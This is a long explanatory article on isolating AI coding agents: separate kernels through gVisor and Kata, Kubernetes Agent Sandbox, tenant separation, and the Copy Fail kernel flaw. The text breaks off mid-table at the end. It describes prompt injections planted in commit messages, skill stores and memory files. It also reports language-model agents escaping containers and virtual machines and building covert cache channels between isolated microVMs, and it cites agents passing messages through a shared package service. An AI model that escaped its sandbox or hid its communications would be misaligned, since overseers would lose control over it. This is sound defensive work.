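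Corporate security teams asked why their endpoint detection software, which watches each computer for signs of an attack, couldn't see what Cowork was doing. To software on the host, the virtual machine looks like a single opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but admits that this is no substitute for live monitoring. On an employer's laptop, a virtual machine may therefore limit the damage a hostile agent can do while making the attack harder to notice.

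### How a pod gets a different kernel

On a cluster, operators can run an agent on a separate kernel without changing the agent. An administrator installs gVisor or Kata Containers on some nodes and creates a RuntimeClass, a Kubernetes object that gives the installed runtime a name. A pod's specification selects the RuntimeClass in the `runtimeClassName` field. The container runtime on the pod's node then starts the containers under gVisor's Sentry or in a Kata virtual machine. Containers in the same pod share one Sentry or one virtual machine, so two customers' agents shouldn't share a pod.

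A pod's `runtimeClassName` field is optional, and most clusters use the node's ordinary shared-kernel runtime if it is omitted. A hosted service could install gVisor on every node and still run Ines's agent on the host kernel because one template omits the field. A misspelt name is safer, since Kubernetes won't run a pod that names a RuntimeClass that doesn't exist. gVisor's developers also say gVisor can't protect against flaws in the software that starts containers, because such a flaw could start a container without gVisor.

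Large services already use both designs. Anthropic runs code for claude.ai in gVisor. Northflank, a hosting company, uses gVisor for some workloads and microVMs for those that need a hardware-enforced boundary. The Kubernetes project Agent Sandbox supports gVisor and Kata because both are popular and have strong communities, according to *Open Collaboration for Secure AI Workloads* (Kaiser, 2025).

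Kata shields the node from Ines's agent, but it doesn't shield her code from the company that owns the node, which can read the virtual machine's memory. Kaiser's answer on the panel was confidential computing, which keeps that memory encrypted while programs use it. Without it, Ines has to trust the hosting company with her source code, whichever kernel her pod uses.

### What the second kernel costs

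Published figures for start-up time are of limited use. Anthropic says Firecracker can start a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory, but doesn't say how either figure was measured. The memory figure covers the monitor, not the guest kernel or the programs that run on it. Other microVMs may behave differently. Docker advertises fast starts without publishing a time. An article on Docker's own site warns that Firecracker's numbers don't apply to Docker's product, and says only that a microVM can start in seconds.

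A virtual machine usually reserves memory in advance, and its guest kernel may keep copies of files that the host also holds in memory. These copies speed up repeated reads but use more memory. gVisor instead takes memory from the host as needed and returns it, as a container would, and it requests file data from the host more often. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* claims that a sandbox starts about as quickly as a process because there is no virtual hardware to set up.

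A service can also avoid setting up each sandbox from scratch by saving a prepared one and restoring it later. In gVisor's own tests, restoring a 2 GiB sandbox took 939 milliseconds from a slow disk and 71 milliseconds when the saved data was already in memory. Older software took 5,106 and 651 milliseconds, respectively. Ines's service could install the language tools once, save the sandbox and restore it for each bug fix.

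#### Files and system calls

gVisor's overhead depends on how often a program makes system calls. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no penalty for a program that spends its time calculating, because that code runs directly on the processor. Anthropic estimates that simple system calls take about twice as long as normal, and that work that constantly opens and closes files takes between 10 and 200 times as long. Installing packages involves many small files, so that step of Ines's bug fix could slow down much more than the rest.

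The file estimates need particular caution. In a forum post, *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, a user reports that random reads and writes were five to six times faster in gVisor than in an ordinary container. Changing gVisor's main file settings made little difference, and the user asked whether the cause could be how gVisor handles files or how the benchmark works. Anyone choosing between gVisor and an ordinary container should time a real build in each.

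The largest published comparison measures compatibility, not speed. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, ran 74,379 test cases from coding datasets in both gVisor and ordinary containers. Tencent uses such cases to train agents, and many resemble the test step of Ines's bug fix. At first, 85.18% passed in gVisor and 86.78% in ordinary containers. The engineers then fixed the problems they found, which raised gVisor's pass rate to 86.91%. The fixes recovered about 1,300 cases, many from a few repositories with the same underlying fault.

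The failures show where gVisor's imitation of Linux can fall short. One small error in how gVisor reported events made the terminal program `tmux` use nearly a full processor core while idle. In other cases the Sentry lacked a system call or system file that programs needed. Slower system calls also made some existing timing faults more likely to appear. One Android build often failed in gVisor because two parts of it used the same folder at once, but it also failed in five of seven runs in an ordinary container.

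Tencent's overall result is good evidence that most coding work runs correctly in gVisor today, but it doesn't guarantee that a given project will. In one set of 89 terminal tasks that all passed in ordinary containers, two still failed in gVisor after the fixes.

#### Hardware and GPUs

MicroVMs need the processor's virtualization features. Many Kubernetes nodes are themselves virtual machines that don't offer those features to the software inside them. Some clouds do allow one virtual machine to run inside another, so Tan and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they say microVMs have to run on bare-metal hosts, meaning physical machines that the customer rents whole. They chose gVisor partly to avoid the expense of those hosts. Its default mode needs no virtualization hardware, so it works on ordinary rented nodes.

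GPU access is harder to judge because neither gVisor's project nor Tencent gives comparative figures. The Sentry has to interpret programs' requests to the GPU driver, and gVisor's code listing on pkg.go.dev includes a package that tracks NVIDIA's driver interface. Relaying those requests also exposes some of the driver's code, which runs in the host kernel. Tan and colleagues found that gVisor was easier to combine with GPUs than microVMs were, though they measured only CPU workloads. Ines's bug fix doesn't need a GPU because the model runs on its provider's servers.

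### Few developers use a sandbox at all

Before designing SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used AI coding agents. Of these, 26 (38.2%) were using a sandbox, seven had stopped using one, and 35 had never tried one. The most common reason for never trying one was that they had never considered it.

Docker argues that developers skip a sandbox if it starts slowly, but the survey suggests that set-up is a bigger nuisance. Of the 33 people who had used a sandbox, eight complained of having to recreate their tools, settings and logins, and eight had trouble with ports and networking. Seven found file sharing difficult or slow. Only four complained that the sandbox was slow or slowed down their machine.

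Prasakis treats the survey as an informal signal and warns against generalising from it. The respondents came largely from Prasakis's professional contacts, a start-up community and university groups, and a third of the agent users worked in security. Prasakis therefore expects the real share of sandbox users to be well below 38.2%. But it could also be higher, because seven of the people who said they had never used a sandbox also said that the one built into their agent was sufficient, so they may not have counted it. Some of those seven may still have had no protection, because most of the agent users surveyed used Claude Code, which Anthropic ships with the sandbox turned off.

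## How kernel flaws test the two cases

In July 2026 Red Hat published an experiment that tested access rules and a separate kernel against two attacks, one on the kernel and one that sent secrets out over the network. The access rules came from OpenShell, a young NVIDIA project for confining agents. The separate kernel came from Kata, which runs each pod in a virtual machine. Red Hat offers Kata as an add-on to OpenShift, its commercial version of Kubernetes. Kata stopped only the kernel attack, OpenShell stopped only the network attack, and a pod with both tools stopped both.

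### Three pods and two attacks

OpenShell uses much the same primitives as Claude Code and Codex. It restricts files with Landlock and runs the agent as an ordinary user with reduced capabilities, a seccomp filter and the no-new-privileges flag. All outgoing connections go through a proxy, which checks the destination, the port and the connecting program, and blocks anything the operator hasn't explicitly allowed.

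Red Hat's engineers started three pods on one cluster. Each ran the coding agent OpenCode with the same container image, settings and model, a version of Google's Gemma. The first pod ran in a Kata virtual machine without OpenShell, the second ran OpenShell in an ordinary container, and the third ran OpenShell inside a Kata virtual machine.

The first attack was a data leak, modelled on Microsoft research into instructions hidden in proposed code changes. The engineers wrote a harmless code change with a commit message that looked like a review checklist but told the agent to send the pod's environment variables, which included API keys, to another server. They never showed the message to the model. They assumed that it would obey and ran the sending command themselves in each pod, while a fourth pod acted as the attacker's server and logged what arrived.

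The other attack used CVE-2026-31431, a Linux flaw known as Copy Fail. Linux keeps copies of recently read files in memory, in an area called the page cache. Copy Fail lets an ordinary process change the cached copy of any file it can read, even without permission to write to that file, and an attacker can use this to gain administrator rights. CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), a notice from a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, warns that integrity checks miss the change because the file on disk stays the same. Containers that start from the same image share cached copies, so a change made in one can appear in another.

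Red Hat's engineers aimed the attack at a harmless text file in the image. After each attempt, they started a new, ordinary pod from the same image on the same node and read the file. If the new pod showed the altered text, the change had crossed from one container to another. They cleared the page cache between tests.

| Attack | Kata only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending secrets to a server outside the allowlist | **Data leaked** | Blocked | Blocked |
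| Copy Fail | File unchanged | **Change reached another container** | File unchanged |

In the OpenShell test, the engineers changed four characters of a text file and saw the change in another pod. They didn't take over the node, although Red Hat's table labels the failure "host compromised". An attacker could instead alter a library that other containers load, and those containers would then run the attacker's code.

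The setup of the leak test made this result almost certain. The Kata pod had no rules for outgoing traffic, though a Kubernetes network policy could probably have blocked the same connection without OpenShell. OpenShell's test was easy to pass because its allowlist held only the model's server. Ines's agent also needs access to a package registry and a Git host, and the Cowork incident showed that data can leave through a permitted address.

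Skipping the model was reasonable because the engineers wanted to know whether the limits hold after the model has failed. But without the model, the experiment can't measure how often an agent would follow the planted instructions.

### Why the rules failed together

None of OpenShell's rules malfunctioned during the kernel attack. Landlock let the process read the text file, as the operator intended. The kernel itself then altered the cached copy while handling a request that the rules allowed, so Landlock had no write to refuse. The no-new-privileges flag applies when a process starts another program, which the flaw doesn't require. The proxy had no traffic to inspect.

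An access rule is a check at one point in the kernel's code. It protects a file only if every route to that file passes through the check, and a kernel flaw can open a route that bypasses it. Red Hat says such a flaw might also let an attacker alter the sandbox. The code of OpenShell's proxy and supervisor sits in the same page cache. Any security tool that shares a kernel with the code it restricts has this weakness.

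#### Blocking the vulnerable interface

A seccomp rule can still help once a flaw is known. For Copy Fail, the rule would block an interface to the kernel's encryption functions. Red Hat dismisses this, saying it would break TLS libraries, which encrypt web traffic. *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026), from CERT-EU, the EU institutions' security team, recommends the block for every container. It also says that disabling the vulnerable kernel module doesn't affect OpenSSL or GnuTLS, two widely used TLS libraries, though it may affect programs set up to use the interface directly.

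Docker's experience supports CERT-EU on that point. Docker (2026) added a block to Docker Engine's default seccomp filter and reports that the change cut off networking for many 32-bit programs, but does not report that it broke TLS. The next release moved the main check to AppArmor and SELinux, two Linux security features that can block the vulnerable interface without disturbing other connections. But full protection requires one of them to be enabled on the host, so CERT-EU was a little optimistic in claiming that a seccomp rule is enough to prevent exploitation.

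OpenShell's failure was therefore avoidable by the time Red Hat published its results, twelve weeks after the flaw became public. Docker's newer rules would probably have stopped the attack on a suitably configured host, and a patched kernel certainly would have. Neither protection was available during the roughly nine years that the vulnerable code was in Linux before anyone reported it. Until then, nobody writing a filter had a particular reason to block that interface.

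#### How long the patch took

Linux's developers committed a fix for the flaw on 1 April 2026. The researchers who found the flaw published it, with a working exploit, on 29 April. Most people get their kernel from a distribution, a packaged version of Linux such as Ubuntu, and CERT-EU found that no distribution had shipped the fix by then. Two days later, Microsoft warned in *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) that a working exploit was in circulation and that the flaw affected cloud systems and Kubernetes workloads.

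Patches then arrived at different speeds. Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:14926* (2026) fixed the company's Linux edition for NVIDIA systems on 7 May, eight days after disclosure. Ubuntu's *USN-8289-2* (2026) fixed an Ubuntu kernel for NVIDIA systems on 25 May, 26 days after disclosure. Docker wrote two days later that Ubuntu had no patch yet, so users of other Ubuntu kernels may have waited longer.

Operators could shorten this gap by updating Docker Engine, which requires restarting only Docker, not the whole machine. This favours access rules, since one new rule can protect every container on a host within minutes. But such a rule protects only against flaws that somebody has already reported, and only if it covers every way of reaching them.

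### What protected the Kata pods

Red Hat sells the layer that passed, so it has a commercial interest in the kernel result. But it has published its deployment files and test code, so others can repeat the experiment. The more serious limitation is that the attack never tested the virtual machine's boundary.

Kata supplied the container's files through VirtioFS, the shared-folder method described earlier, and Copy Fail couldn't alter the cached copies there. The text file therefore didn't change, even inside the virtual machine. Red Hat argues that the virtual machine's boundary would have contained a successful attack, but its engineers never saw that happen. A Kata pod that keeps its files on a virtual disk might be vulnerable inside the guest.

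CERT/CC, which has no product to sell, reaches the same conclusion about the boundary. A guest kernel can have the Copy Fail flaw, but the processor keeps the guest's memory separate from the host's. An attacker therefore can't use the flaw directly to get from the guest to the host, so the damage stays within one virtual machine.

Red Hat didn't test gVisor, so its result is evidence only for Kata, not for separate kernels in general. Copy Fail probably wouldn't work on gVisor's Sentry, which shares no code with Linux, but someone should still test it.

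#### When the agent controls the guest

Even if the boundary holds, an attacker who controls the guest kernel can use everything the host has shared with the guest. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM* reported in July 2026 that researchers had used a guest-kernel flaw, CVE-2026-46331, to reach a Mac's other files from a local Cowork session. According to the article, Anthropic closed their report without a direct fix, though Cowork now runs in the cloud by default. If that account is right, the host had shared much more than the user's chosen folder and relied on the guest kernel to keep the agent out of the rest.

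The pod with both layers has a similar weakness, which Red Hat couldn't have found by running its two attacks separately. OpenShell ran inside the virtual machine, so it depended on the guest kernel. An attacker who compromised that kernel might alter the proxy and then send the secrets out without attacking the host. A network policy enforced outside the virtual machine should still work after this attack, so it would be safer for operators who combine the layers to keep at least one limit on outgoing traffic there.

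The outer virtual machine is still useful against both kernel flaws and other flaws. In August 2026 NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2026-65093, a flaw in OpenShell that could let an attacker escape its sandbox. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026), a copy of the public record, gives it a severity score of 9.9 out of 10. The record attributes the flaw to how OpenShell looks for files it needs, not to the kernel, and lists versions up to 0.0.33 as affected. An attacker who used this flaw to escape OpenShell inside a Kata pod should still have to escape the virtual machine to reach the node.

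### One laptop and one shared node

If Ines's laptop runs Linux, a flaw like Copy Fail puts everything on it at risk, but the loss would be mostly hers. The exploit would first have to reach the laptop, for example through a planted instruction or a malicious package.

A hostile customer can upload the exploit to the hosted service's node. Docker warns that a change to the page cache can affect other workloads on the same node, including those that share parts of an image. Hosted coding services are likely to have many such workloads, since it makes sense to start every customer's agent from the same image. CERT-EU told operators to prioritize protecting Kubernetes nodes and the machines that automatically build and test code from untrusted sources.

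Adding tenants increases both the chance of an attack and the damage from one. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of running a working exploit before the patch arrives. The laptop has one tenant, so the expected number of people exposed is 0.001. On a node with 100 independent tenants, the chance that at least one of them runs the exploit is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. If one attack exposes everyone on the node, the expected number exposed is about 9.5.

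If each of those 100 tenants has a separate kernel and the boundaries hold, each attack exposes one tenant instead of 100. The expected number of tenants exposed falls from 9.5 to 0.1, even though each tenant is just as likely to run the exploit. For one person on a laptop, a separate kernel can't reduce the number of people exposed, but it can protect the files that the virtual machine can't reach.

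### When each position is right

Access rules on a shared kernel are sensible when the operator can patch quickly. A developer who installs kernel updates as they appear, and restarts to apply them, is exposed to known flaws for days or weeks. A company that leaves nodes running for months is exposed for much longer and has more reason to use separate kernels. Guest kernels need patches too, but a delay there puts one tenant at risk rather than the whole node.

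Patching is enough only if hostile code is unlikely to arrive before the fix. That is a fair assumption for Ines when she works on her own repository with packages she already uses. It is weaker if her agent reads bug reports from the public or installs unfamiliar packages, and it fails for a service that runs strangers' projects.

The agent may also write the hostile code itself. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's SandboxEscapeBench found that language models could break out of containers in which researchers had planted known weaknesses. A more recent escape, by OpenAI's agents before the Hugging Face attack in July, happened outside that benchmark. AI also helps people find new flaws. CERT/CC credits the discovery of Copy Fail to a researcher working with an AI-based tool. Faster discovery should lead to more patches in the long run, but it makes operators who patch slowly easier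 to attack.

A node with more than one tenant needs a separate kernel for each one unless the tenants already trust one another with their data. Several agents working for Ines on the same project could reasonably share a kernel, but agents working for different companies shouldn't, because neither company can judge what the other's agent will run.

A virtual machine also has to keep the developer's other files out of the guest. If Ines shares her whole home folder with it, the agent can read her SSH keys without any kernel flaw. A shared kernel with access rules that block reads of those keys would protect her better. Anthropic lets administrators of one version of Claude Desktop restrict which folders employees may attach, but this helps only if the virtual machine has no other shared folder an attacker can reach. Whoever sets up the virtual machine therefore has to check everything the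 host shares with the guest, including folders that only the guest's administrator account is supposed to open.

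## Moving agents to a cluster and separating tenants

The surest way to keep Ines's private files out of a sandbox is to run the agent on a machine that has never held them. Supporters of this approach start a remote machine for one job, copy the repository to it and destroy it when the job ends. Nobody has to write rules to protect her home folder or saved logins, because neither exists on that machine.

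### A machine without the developer's files

Anthropic's claude.ai runs code that Claude writes, such as a program to analyse an uploaded spreadsheet, in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container's files last only for that session.

A sandbox on a laptop can rarely be so strict. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that Codex leaves most of the disk readable, sometimes including files that contain keys, because compilers and build tools depend on files outside the repository. A remote machine avoids this compromise because its disk holds only the repository and the tools the service installed.

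Running the agent on a remote machine also requires less of the user. In comparing its products, Anthropic lists the need to interpret shell commands as a drawback of Claude Code but not of claude.ai. If the agent wipes the remote disk by mistake, the user loses one session's work.

The drawback is that the agent can do less. Anthropic acknowledges that claude.ai's agent has no lasting workspace and can't reach the user's own files. OpenAI keeps Codex on the laptop partly because many developers have customized their laptops, and recreating that setup in a container takes effort. Ines's invoicing program would probably move easily, but a project that needs a phone plugged into her laptop would not.

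Nor does the move close every vector, since the remote agent still receives the invoicing code and the right to push a branch.

### What the move puts at risk instead

The main objection to moving agents to a cluster is that the cluster also contains things worth attacking. Code that escapes from a container on Ines's laptop can reach her files. On a cluster node, it reaches a kernel that other customers use, as Superuser explains in its report on the Kata panel. From there an attacker can list the cluster's other workloads, move between machines and attack the control plane, which can start or stop anything in the cluster. Nodes usually have an identity with the cloud provider too, so the damage may spread to the company's cloud account.

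Screening customers wouldn't remove this risk. Zvonko Kaiser reminded the panel of the XZ backdoor, malicious code that an attacker hid in a widely trusted Linux compression library. Ines is honest, but her agent could install a package with a similar backdoor and attack the node without her knowledge.

Anthropic made the same exchange of risks when it prepared to run code in claude.ai. Most of the preparation was conventional security work on network settings, logins between internal services, and the software that starts and stops containers. Anthropic focused its reviews on the parts it had built itself, because gVisor and seccomp had already withstood years of attacks. Few companies have Anthropic's security staff, and Ines can't inspect the work of whichever service she chooses.

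### What Agent Sandbox creates

Operators increasingly have a standard way to start agents on Kubernetes. In November 2025, Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* announced Agent Sandbox, an open-source project within Kubernetes. Kubernetes handles many identical copies of a web service well, but an agent needs a single machine that keeps its name and files, and that machine is idle most of the time. According to the Kubernetes project, operators could build this setup from older Kubernetes components, but would need three separate objects for every agent.

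The installation instructions in Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* use version 1.0.2. The programming interface is still marked as beta, so operators should expect some changes. It has four main objects:

| Object | What it creates |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | One pod with a fixed hostname, optional storage that survives restarts, and controls for pausing, resuming and scheduled deletion |
| SandboxTemplate | No pod, only a reusable description of one, including its image, resource limits and initial security settings |
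| SandboxWarmPool | A supply of sandboxes, built from a template and started before anyone needs them |
| SandboxClaim | A request that takes over one of the waiting sandboxes |

Suppose Ines's hosted service keeps 20 sandboxes running in reserve. When her bug report arrives, the service creates a claim, and Agent Sandbox's controller assigns her one of them. If none is left, the controller creates one, according to *Agent Sandbox*, a guide to an earlier version by the hosting company Cloudfleet. Starting a new pod takes about a second. That delay matters little for one bug fix, but Google wants each tool call to have its own sandbox, and starting a new pod for each of 60 calls would add about a minute.

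#### What the project leaves to the operator

Agent Sandbox starts and manages pods, but it doesn't isolate them. Isolation comes from a runtime such as gVisor or Kata, which the operator has to install and select. The simplest example in the documentation specifies only a name and an image, so on most clusters its pod would call the node's kernel directly, like any ordinary pod.

Red Hat (2026) says that a Sandbox needs no particular runtime, and that an administrator turns on Kata when the threat model requires it, such as on a cluster with several tenants. Kubernetes' own announcement calls the pods in a warm pool "fully isolated", but that is true only if the operator has written the template to isolate them.

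The operator also has to set resource limits, decide who may create claims and arrange what happens to old storage. The fixed hostname helps agents on one project find each other, but it also gives a hostile customer an address to try, unless a network policy blocks the traffic.

### Four ways to separate tenants

A hypothetical cluster with one hostile customer shows how far each form of separation limits the damage. The cluster runs 400 pods for 100 customers on 10 nodes. Each customer has four pods, all on the same node, and each node runs 40 pods for 10 customers.

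The table shows how many pods, including its own, this customer could reach after each of four kinds of failure. Each row keeps the protections from the rows above it.

| Separation | Overly broad permission in the cluster | Flaw in the kernel the pod calls | Full escape to the node | Takeover of the control plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond ordinary containers | 400 | 40 | 40 | 400 |
| A namespace for each customer | **4** | 40 | 40 | 400 |
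| A kernel for each pod | 4 | **1** | 40 | 400 |
| A node for each customer | 4 | 1 | **4** | 400 |
| A cluster for each customer | 4 | 1 | 4 | **4** |

#### Namespaces, access control and quotas

A Kubernetes namespace is a named section of the cluster's records, unrelated to the Linux namespaces described earlier. Access control can limit an account's rights to one namespace. Suppose the service mistakenly lets every pod's account open a shell in the other pods in its namespace. The hostile customer can then enter all 400 pods if all the customers share a namespace, but only its own four if each customer has a separate one.

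Namespaces separate tenants only in the control plane. They don't determine which node a pod runs on, and they don't block network traffic by themselves. All 40 pods on a node still call the same kernel, so a kernel flaw exposes all of them.

Customers can also harm each other by using up a node's resources. A test with a memory leak could fill the node's memory, and Linux or Kubernetes might then stop other customers' pods to free some. Control groups cap how much each container can use. Giving a program a private view of the machine hides the other pods but doesn't limit how much of the machine it uses, as AI Engineer, a conference organiser, points out in its guide to sandboxes.

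A quota adds a cap on the total resources in a namespace. Say each node has 64 GB of memory and needs 4 GB for its own software. If the operator caps each pod at 1.5 GB, 40 pods can use no more than the remaining 60 GB. A quota of 6 GB per customer allows four such pods, and Kubernetes refuses a fifth. Without the quota, a customer could start dozens of pods, each within the 1.5 GB cap. But Kubernetes' standard quotas don't cap disk speed or network bandwidth, so one busy customer can still slow the others down.

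#### A kernel for each pod

gVisor and Kata give each pod its own kernel, so on a node with 40 pods, a flaw in that kernel exposes one pod instead of all 40. An attacker who fully escapes the sandbox is still on the node where the other 39 pods run.

Escapes from virtual machines are possible. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes how the company used teams of agents to attack copies of its research systems. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents discovered previously unknown flaws and ways out of virtual machines. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI has disclosed and fixed flaws in several virtual machines.

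OpenAI gave those agents unusually good conditions, including source code, configuration details and documents describing possible weaknesses. The tests also used hundreds of billions of tokens, the units of text that models process. A hostile customer would normally know less about the service, but much of the software is open source, so he could study that part just as closely. Red Hat's experiment never tested the virtual machine's boundary, and OpenAI's results are a good reason not to assume that the boundary will always hold.

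#### Dedicated nodes

If each customer has its own node, an attacker who escapes from a pod to the node finds only the same customer's four pods. The operator needs both a taint, which keeps other customers' pods off the node, and a node selector, which keeps the customer's own pods from running elsewhere, such as on a shared node. Customers who can write their own pod specifications could also copy another customer's settings, so the operator has to check or overwrite what they submit.

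Kubernetes normally lets a node read only the secrets that its own pods need, which helps contain the escape. But most clusters run some system pods on every node, for tasks such as monitoring and networking. If one of those pods has broad permissions over the cluster, an attacker on the node can use those permissions to reach the control plane, and from there all 400 pods.

Dedicated nodes also cost more. In the example, the shared arrangement needs 10 nodes with 64 GB each, or 640 GB in total. With 100 smaller nodes, each node needs 6 GB for the customer's pods and 4 GB for the node's own software, so the total is 1,000 GB, or 56% more. The warm pool also grows, because Kubernetes can't move a running pod to another node and each customer therefore needs a separate supply of waiting sandboxes. Keeping one spare for each of 100 customers requires 100 idle pods, while a shared pool might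 need only 20.

#### Separate clusters

If each customer has a separate cluster with its own control plane, an attacker who takes over one control plane exposes four pods instead of 400. The operator now has 100 control planes to update and monitor. Most operators would automate that work, and the system that updates every cluster becomes a valuable target. If all the clusters belong to one cloud account, an attacker who takes over its administrator's login can still reach every customer.

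For a service like the one Ines uses, namespaces with quotas and a separate kernel for each pod seem a sensible minimum. Dedicated nodes are worth the price for customers whose code is especially valuable, or for users who can sign up anonymously. Separate clusters make the most sense for a few large customers who will pay for them.

### Data that outlives a tenant

The counts above assume that a pod serves one customer and is then deleted. A warm pool is safe in this respect if nobody has used the waiting pods before. It is dangerous for a service to clear the workspace after one customer and give the same pod to another. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation* covers this risk under the heading "Reuse is not reset".

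If the service deletes Ines's repository and returns her pod to the pool, copies of her code might remain in a build cache, or her token in a settings file. A hostile customer who used the pod before Ines could also leave behind an altered library or a background process that would act on her code.

The safest rule is to delete a pod and its storage after one tenant has used them. A warm pool makes this practical because the replacement pod starts before anyone needs it. According to Cloudfleet's guide, an application releases a sandbox by deleting its claim. Operators should confirm that this destroys the pod in the version and configuration they run.

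Some designs put several agents in the same pod. *Why sandboxing your agent is not enough*, a blog post from the software company Solo.io, describes agent-substrate, which runs agents on a small pool of worker pods to save money while the agents are idle. The post shows seven agents sharing one worker. A flaw that exposes that pod could expose all seven agents, so it would be unwise to let different customers share a pool of workers.

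#### Snapshots

A snapshot is a saved copy of a sandbox that a service can restore later. Google's hosted version of Agent Sandbox can save an idle agent as a snapshot, suspend it, and resume it in seconds, according to *Kubernetes Agent Sandbox*, an independent guide. If the snapshot includes memory, it includes any passwords or keys programs were using at the time.

The service can safely share a snapshot that it took after installing the language tools and before any customer's data arrived. A snapshot from the middle of Ines's bug fix contains her code and perhaps her token, so only she should get it back. Deleting her pod doesn't delete that snapshot, so the operator has to remove it separately.

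Even a clean snapshot can be insecure. If a program seeded its random number generator before the snapshot, every restored copy might produce the same numbers, including ones meant to be secret. Restoring a virtual machine also restores its old guest kernel, with any flaws the operator has since patched elsewhere. Services should rebuild their shared snapshots whenever they patch, and have programs generate new keys after each restore.

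#### Volumes and caches

Agent Sandbox can attach storage that survives a restart. When a customer no longer needs a volume, Kubernetes either deletes or retains it, depending on the volume's reclaim policy. Retaining it protects against accidental loss but leaves the customer's data in place until an administrator removes it. A build cache that several customers can write to is riskier still, because one customer could alter a library that another's build then uses. A read-only cache avoids that risk and keeps most of the speed.

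Persistent storage is a problem even with one tenant. Anthropic warns that if an attacker plants instructions in an agent's memory files or workspace, the agent loads them again at the start of every session. Claude.ai discards its containers after each session, which removes any instructions planted in their files. Agent Sandbox supports both long-lived and disposable agents, so operators who want disposable ones should set a deletion time and attach a persistent volume only if they have a reason to.

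### Shared skills on a laptop

Several sandboxes on one laptop can affect each other in the same way, even if each has its own virtual machine. In Docker Sandboxes, agents can share a store of skills, which are instructions and scripts for particular tasks. The store is on the laptop, and by default Docker shares it as a read-only folder with each supported agent's sandbox.

Users can let a sandbox write to the store. Suppose Ines does this for an agent that handles bug reports from the public, while another agent works on the invoicing program. An instruction planted in a bug report could lead the first agent to change a script in the store, and the second agent might later run that script with access to the invoicing code. Making the store read-only for the second agent wouldn't help, because it would still read the changed script. Docker acknowledges that the store puts the participating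 sandboxes inside one trust boundary.

The default is reasonable if Ines edits the skills herself and no sandbox can write to them. She can also exclude a sandbox from the store altogether, which would be wise if its agent reads text from strangers. Docker's sandboxes can't contact each other directly over the network, so the store may be the easiest route between them that the user can overlook.

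### Agents that communicate across virtual machines

In its October tests, OpenAI also checked whether agents could communicate after it had removed every permitted channel. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that the agents ran in separate microVMs on shared hosts, with no network link or shared writable files between them. OpenAI asked them to exchange made-up secrets, and they succeeded through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that the virtual machines shared. Other tests found channels through shared storage, competition for processor time and a shared cache of security certificates.

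This is called a covert channel. It needs a cooperating program at each end, unlike a side channel, which works without the victim's cooperation. A hostile customer would therefore need a pod on the same physical machine as Ines's agent and a way to influence that agent, perhaps through a planted instruction. The agent could then pass her secret to his pod without creating network traffic that a monitor could detect.

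Several details make the result less alarming. OpenAI told the agents to look for such channels, and in most of the tests it also identified the channel or supplied a way to use it. Most of the channels were slow and hard for the models to exploit. OpenAI also notes that its research systems differ from the ones customers use. Researchers had already shown the basic weakness in 2017, when they made two virtual machines in Amazon's cloud communicate through a processor cache fast enough to carry a remote login session. Now an agent can build such a channel on request.

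Slow channels can still leak short secrets. At an illustrative rate of one bit per second, an agent could send a 256-bit key in just over four minutes, but 10 MB of source code would take about two and a half years. Short-lived keys reduce the risk, since a stolen key may expire before anyone can use it.

Dedicated nodes help only if each node is a whole physical machine. Many cloud nodes are virtual machines that share a server, and possibly parts of its processor, with other companies' virtual machines. Engadget reports that OpenAI has added checks for agents that try to work together to its monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes ongoing tests of whether isolated agents can communicate.

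Most operators should look at ordinary shared services first. In the months before the Hugging Face attack, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged messages through an internal package service they could all reach, which required no special use of the processor. A hosted coding service is likely to offer every customer's agent a similar package service, and it should let agents download packages without letting them leave anything there for other agents to read.

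## Which files an agent can read and change

An agent's access to files raises three questions: what it can read, what it can change, and what later uses the files it changed. Sandboxes tend to restrict changes more tightly than reading. The third question is easy to miss because the damage comes after the agent has stopped, when a developer's editor, Git client or build server runs something the agent was allowed to write.

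### An open disk or a single folder

*Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), a comparison from the security company Pillar, lists Claude Code as reading only the current folder. Anthropic's current documentation contradicts this, so a reader who relied on Pillar's table would wrongly think that Claude Code couldn't read Ines's other projects.

OpenAI deliberately gives Codex broad read access, as its work on Windows shows. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex runs commands on Windows under separate user accounts. Windows doesn't normally let one user read another's profile folder, so these accounts couldn't read the developer's files. OpenAI added a set-up step that gives them read access to the profile and the main program folders.

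Cowork and Docker Sandboxes instead mount only chosen folders in a virtual machine. Users can attach more folders, but the University of Cambridge's guidance on Docker Sandboxes advises doing so only when the agent needs them. If Ines forgets to mount a folder, a command fails and she notices, but if she forgets a rule blocking a private file on an open disk, the file stays readable and she may never find out.

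Codex and Claude Code can both come close to the single-folder arrangement. OpenAI's example Codex profile denies reads everywhere except the workspace and a small set of system tools. A Claude Code setting blocks commands from reading the home folder and other places that hold user files, except for the working folders.

In Claude Code, a `denyRead` rule stops shell commands from reading a file but doesn't stop the agent's own Read tool. A permission rule that denies reading stops both. On Linux and Windows, Codex turns a pattern such as "every file ending in `.env`" into a list of matching files before the sandbox starts, so a matching file that appears later, or that is deeper in the directory tree than the search goes, might stay readable.

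A `.env` file holds a program's passwords and settings, and developers usually tell Git to ignore it. The table shows whether Ines's agent could read one in the invoicing folder.

| Arrangement | Her other projects | An ignored `.env` file in the workspace | When changes reach her laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
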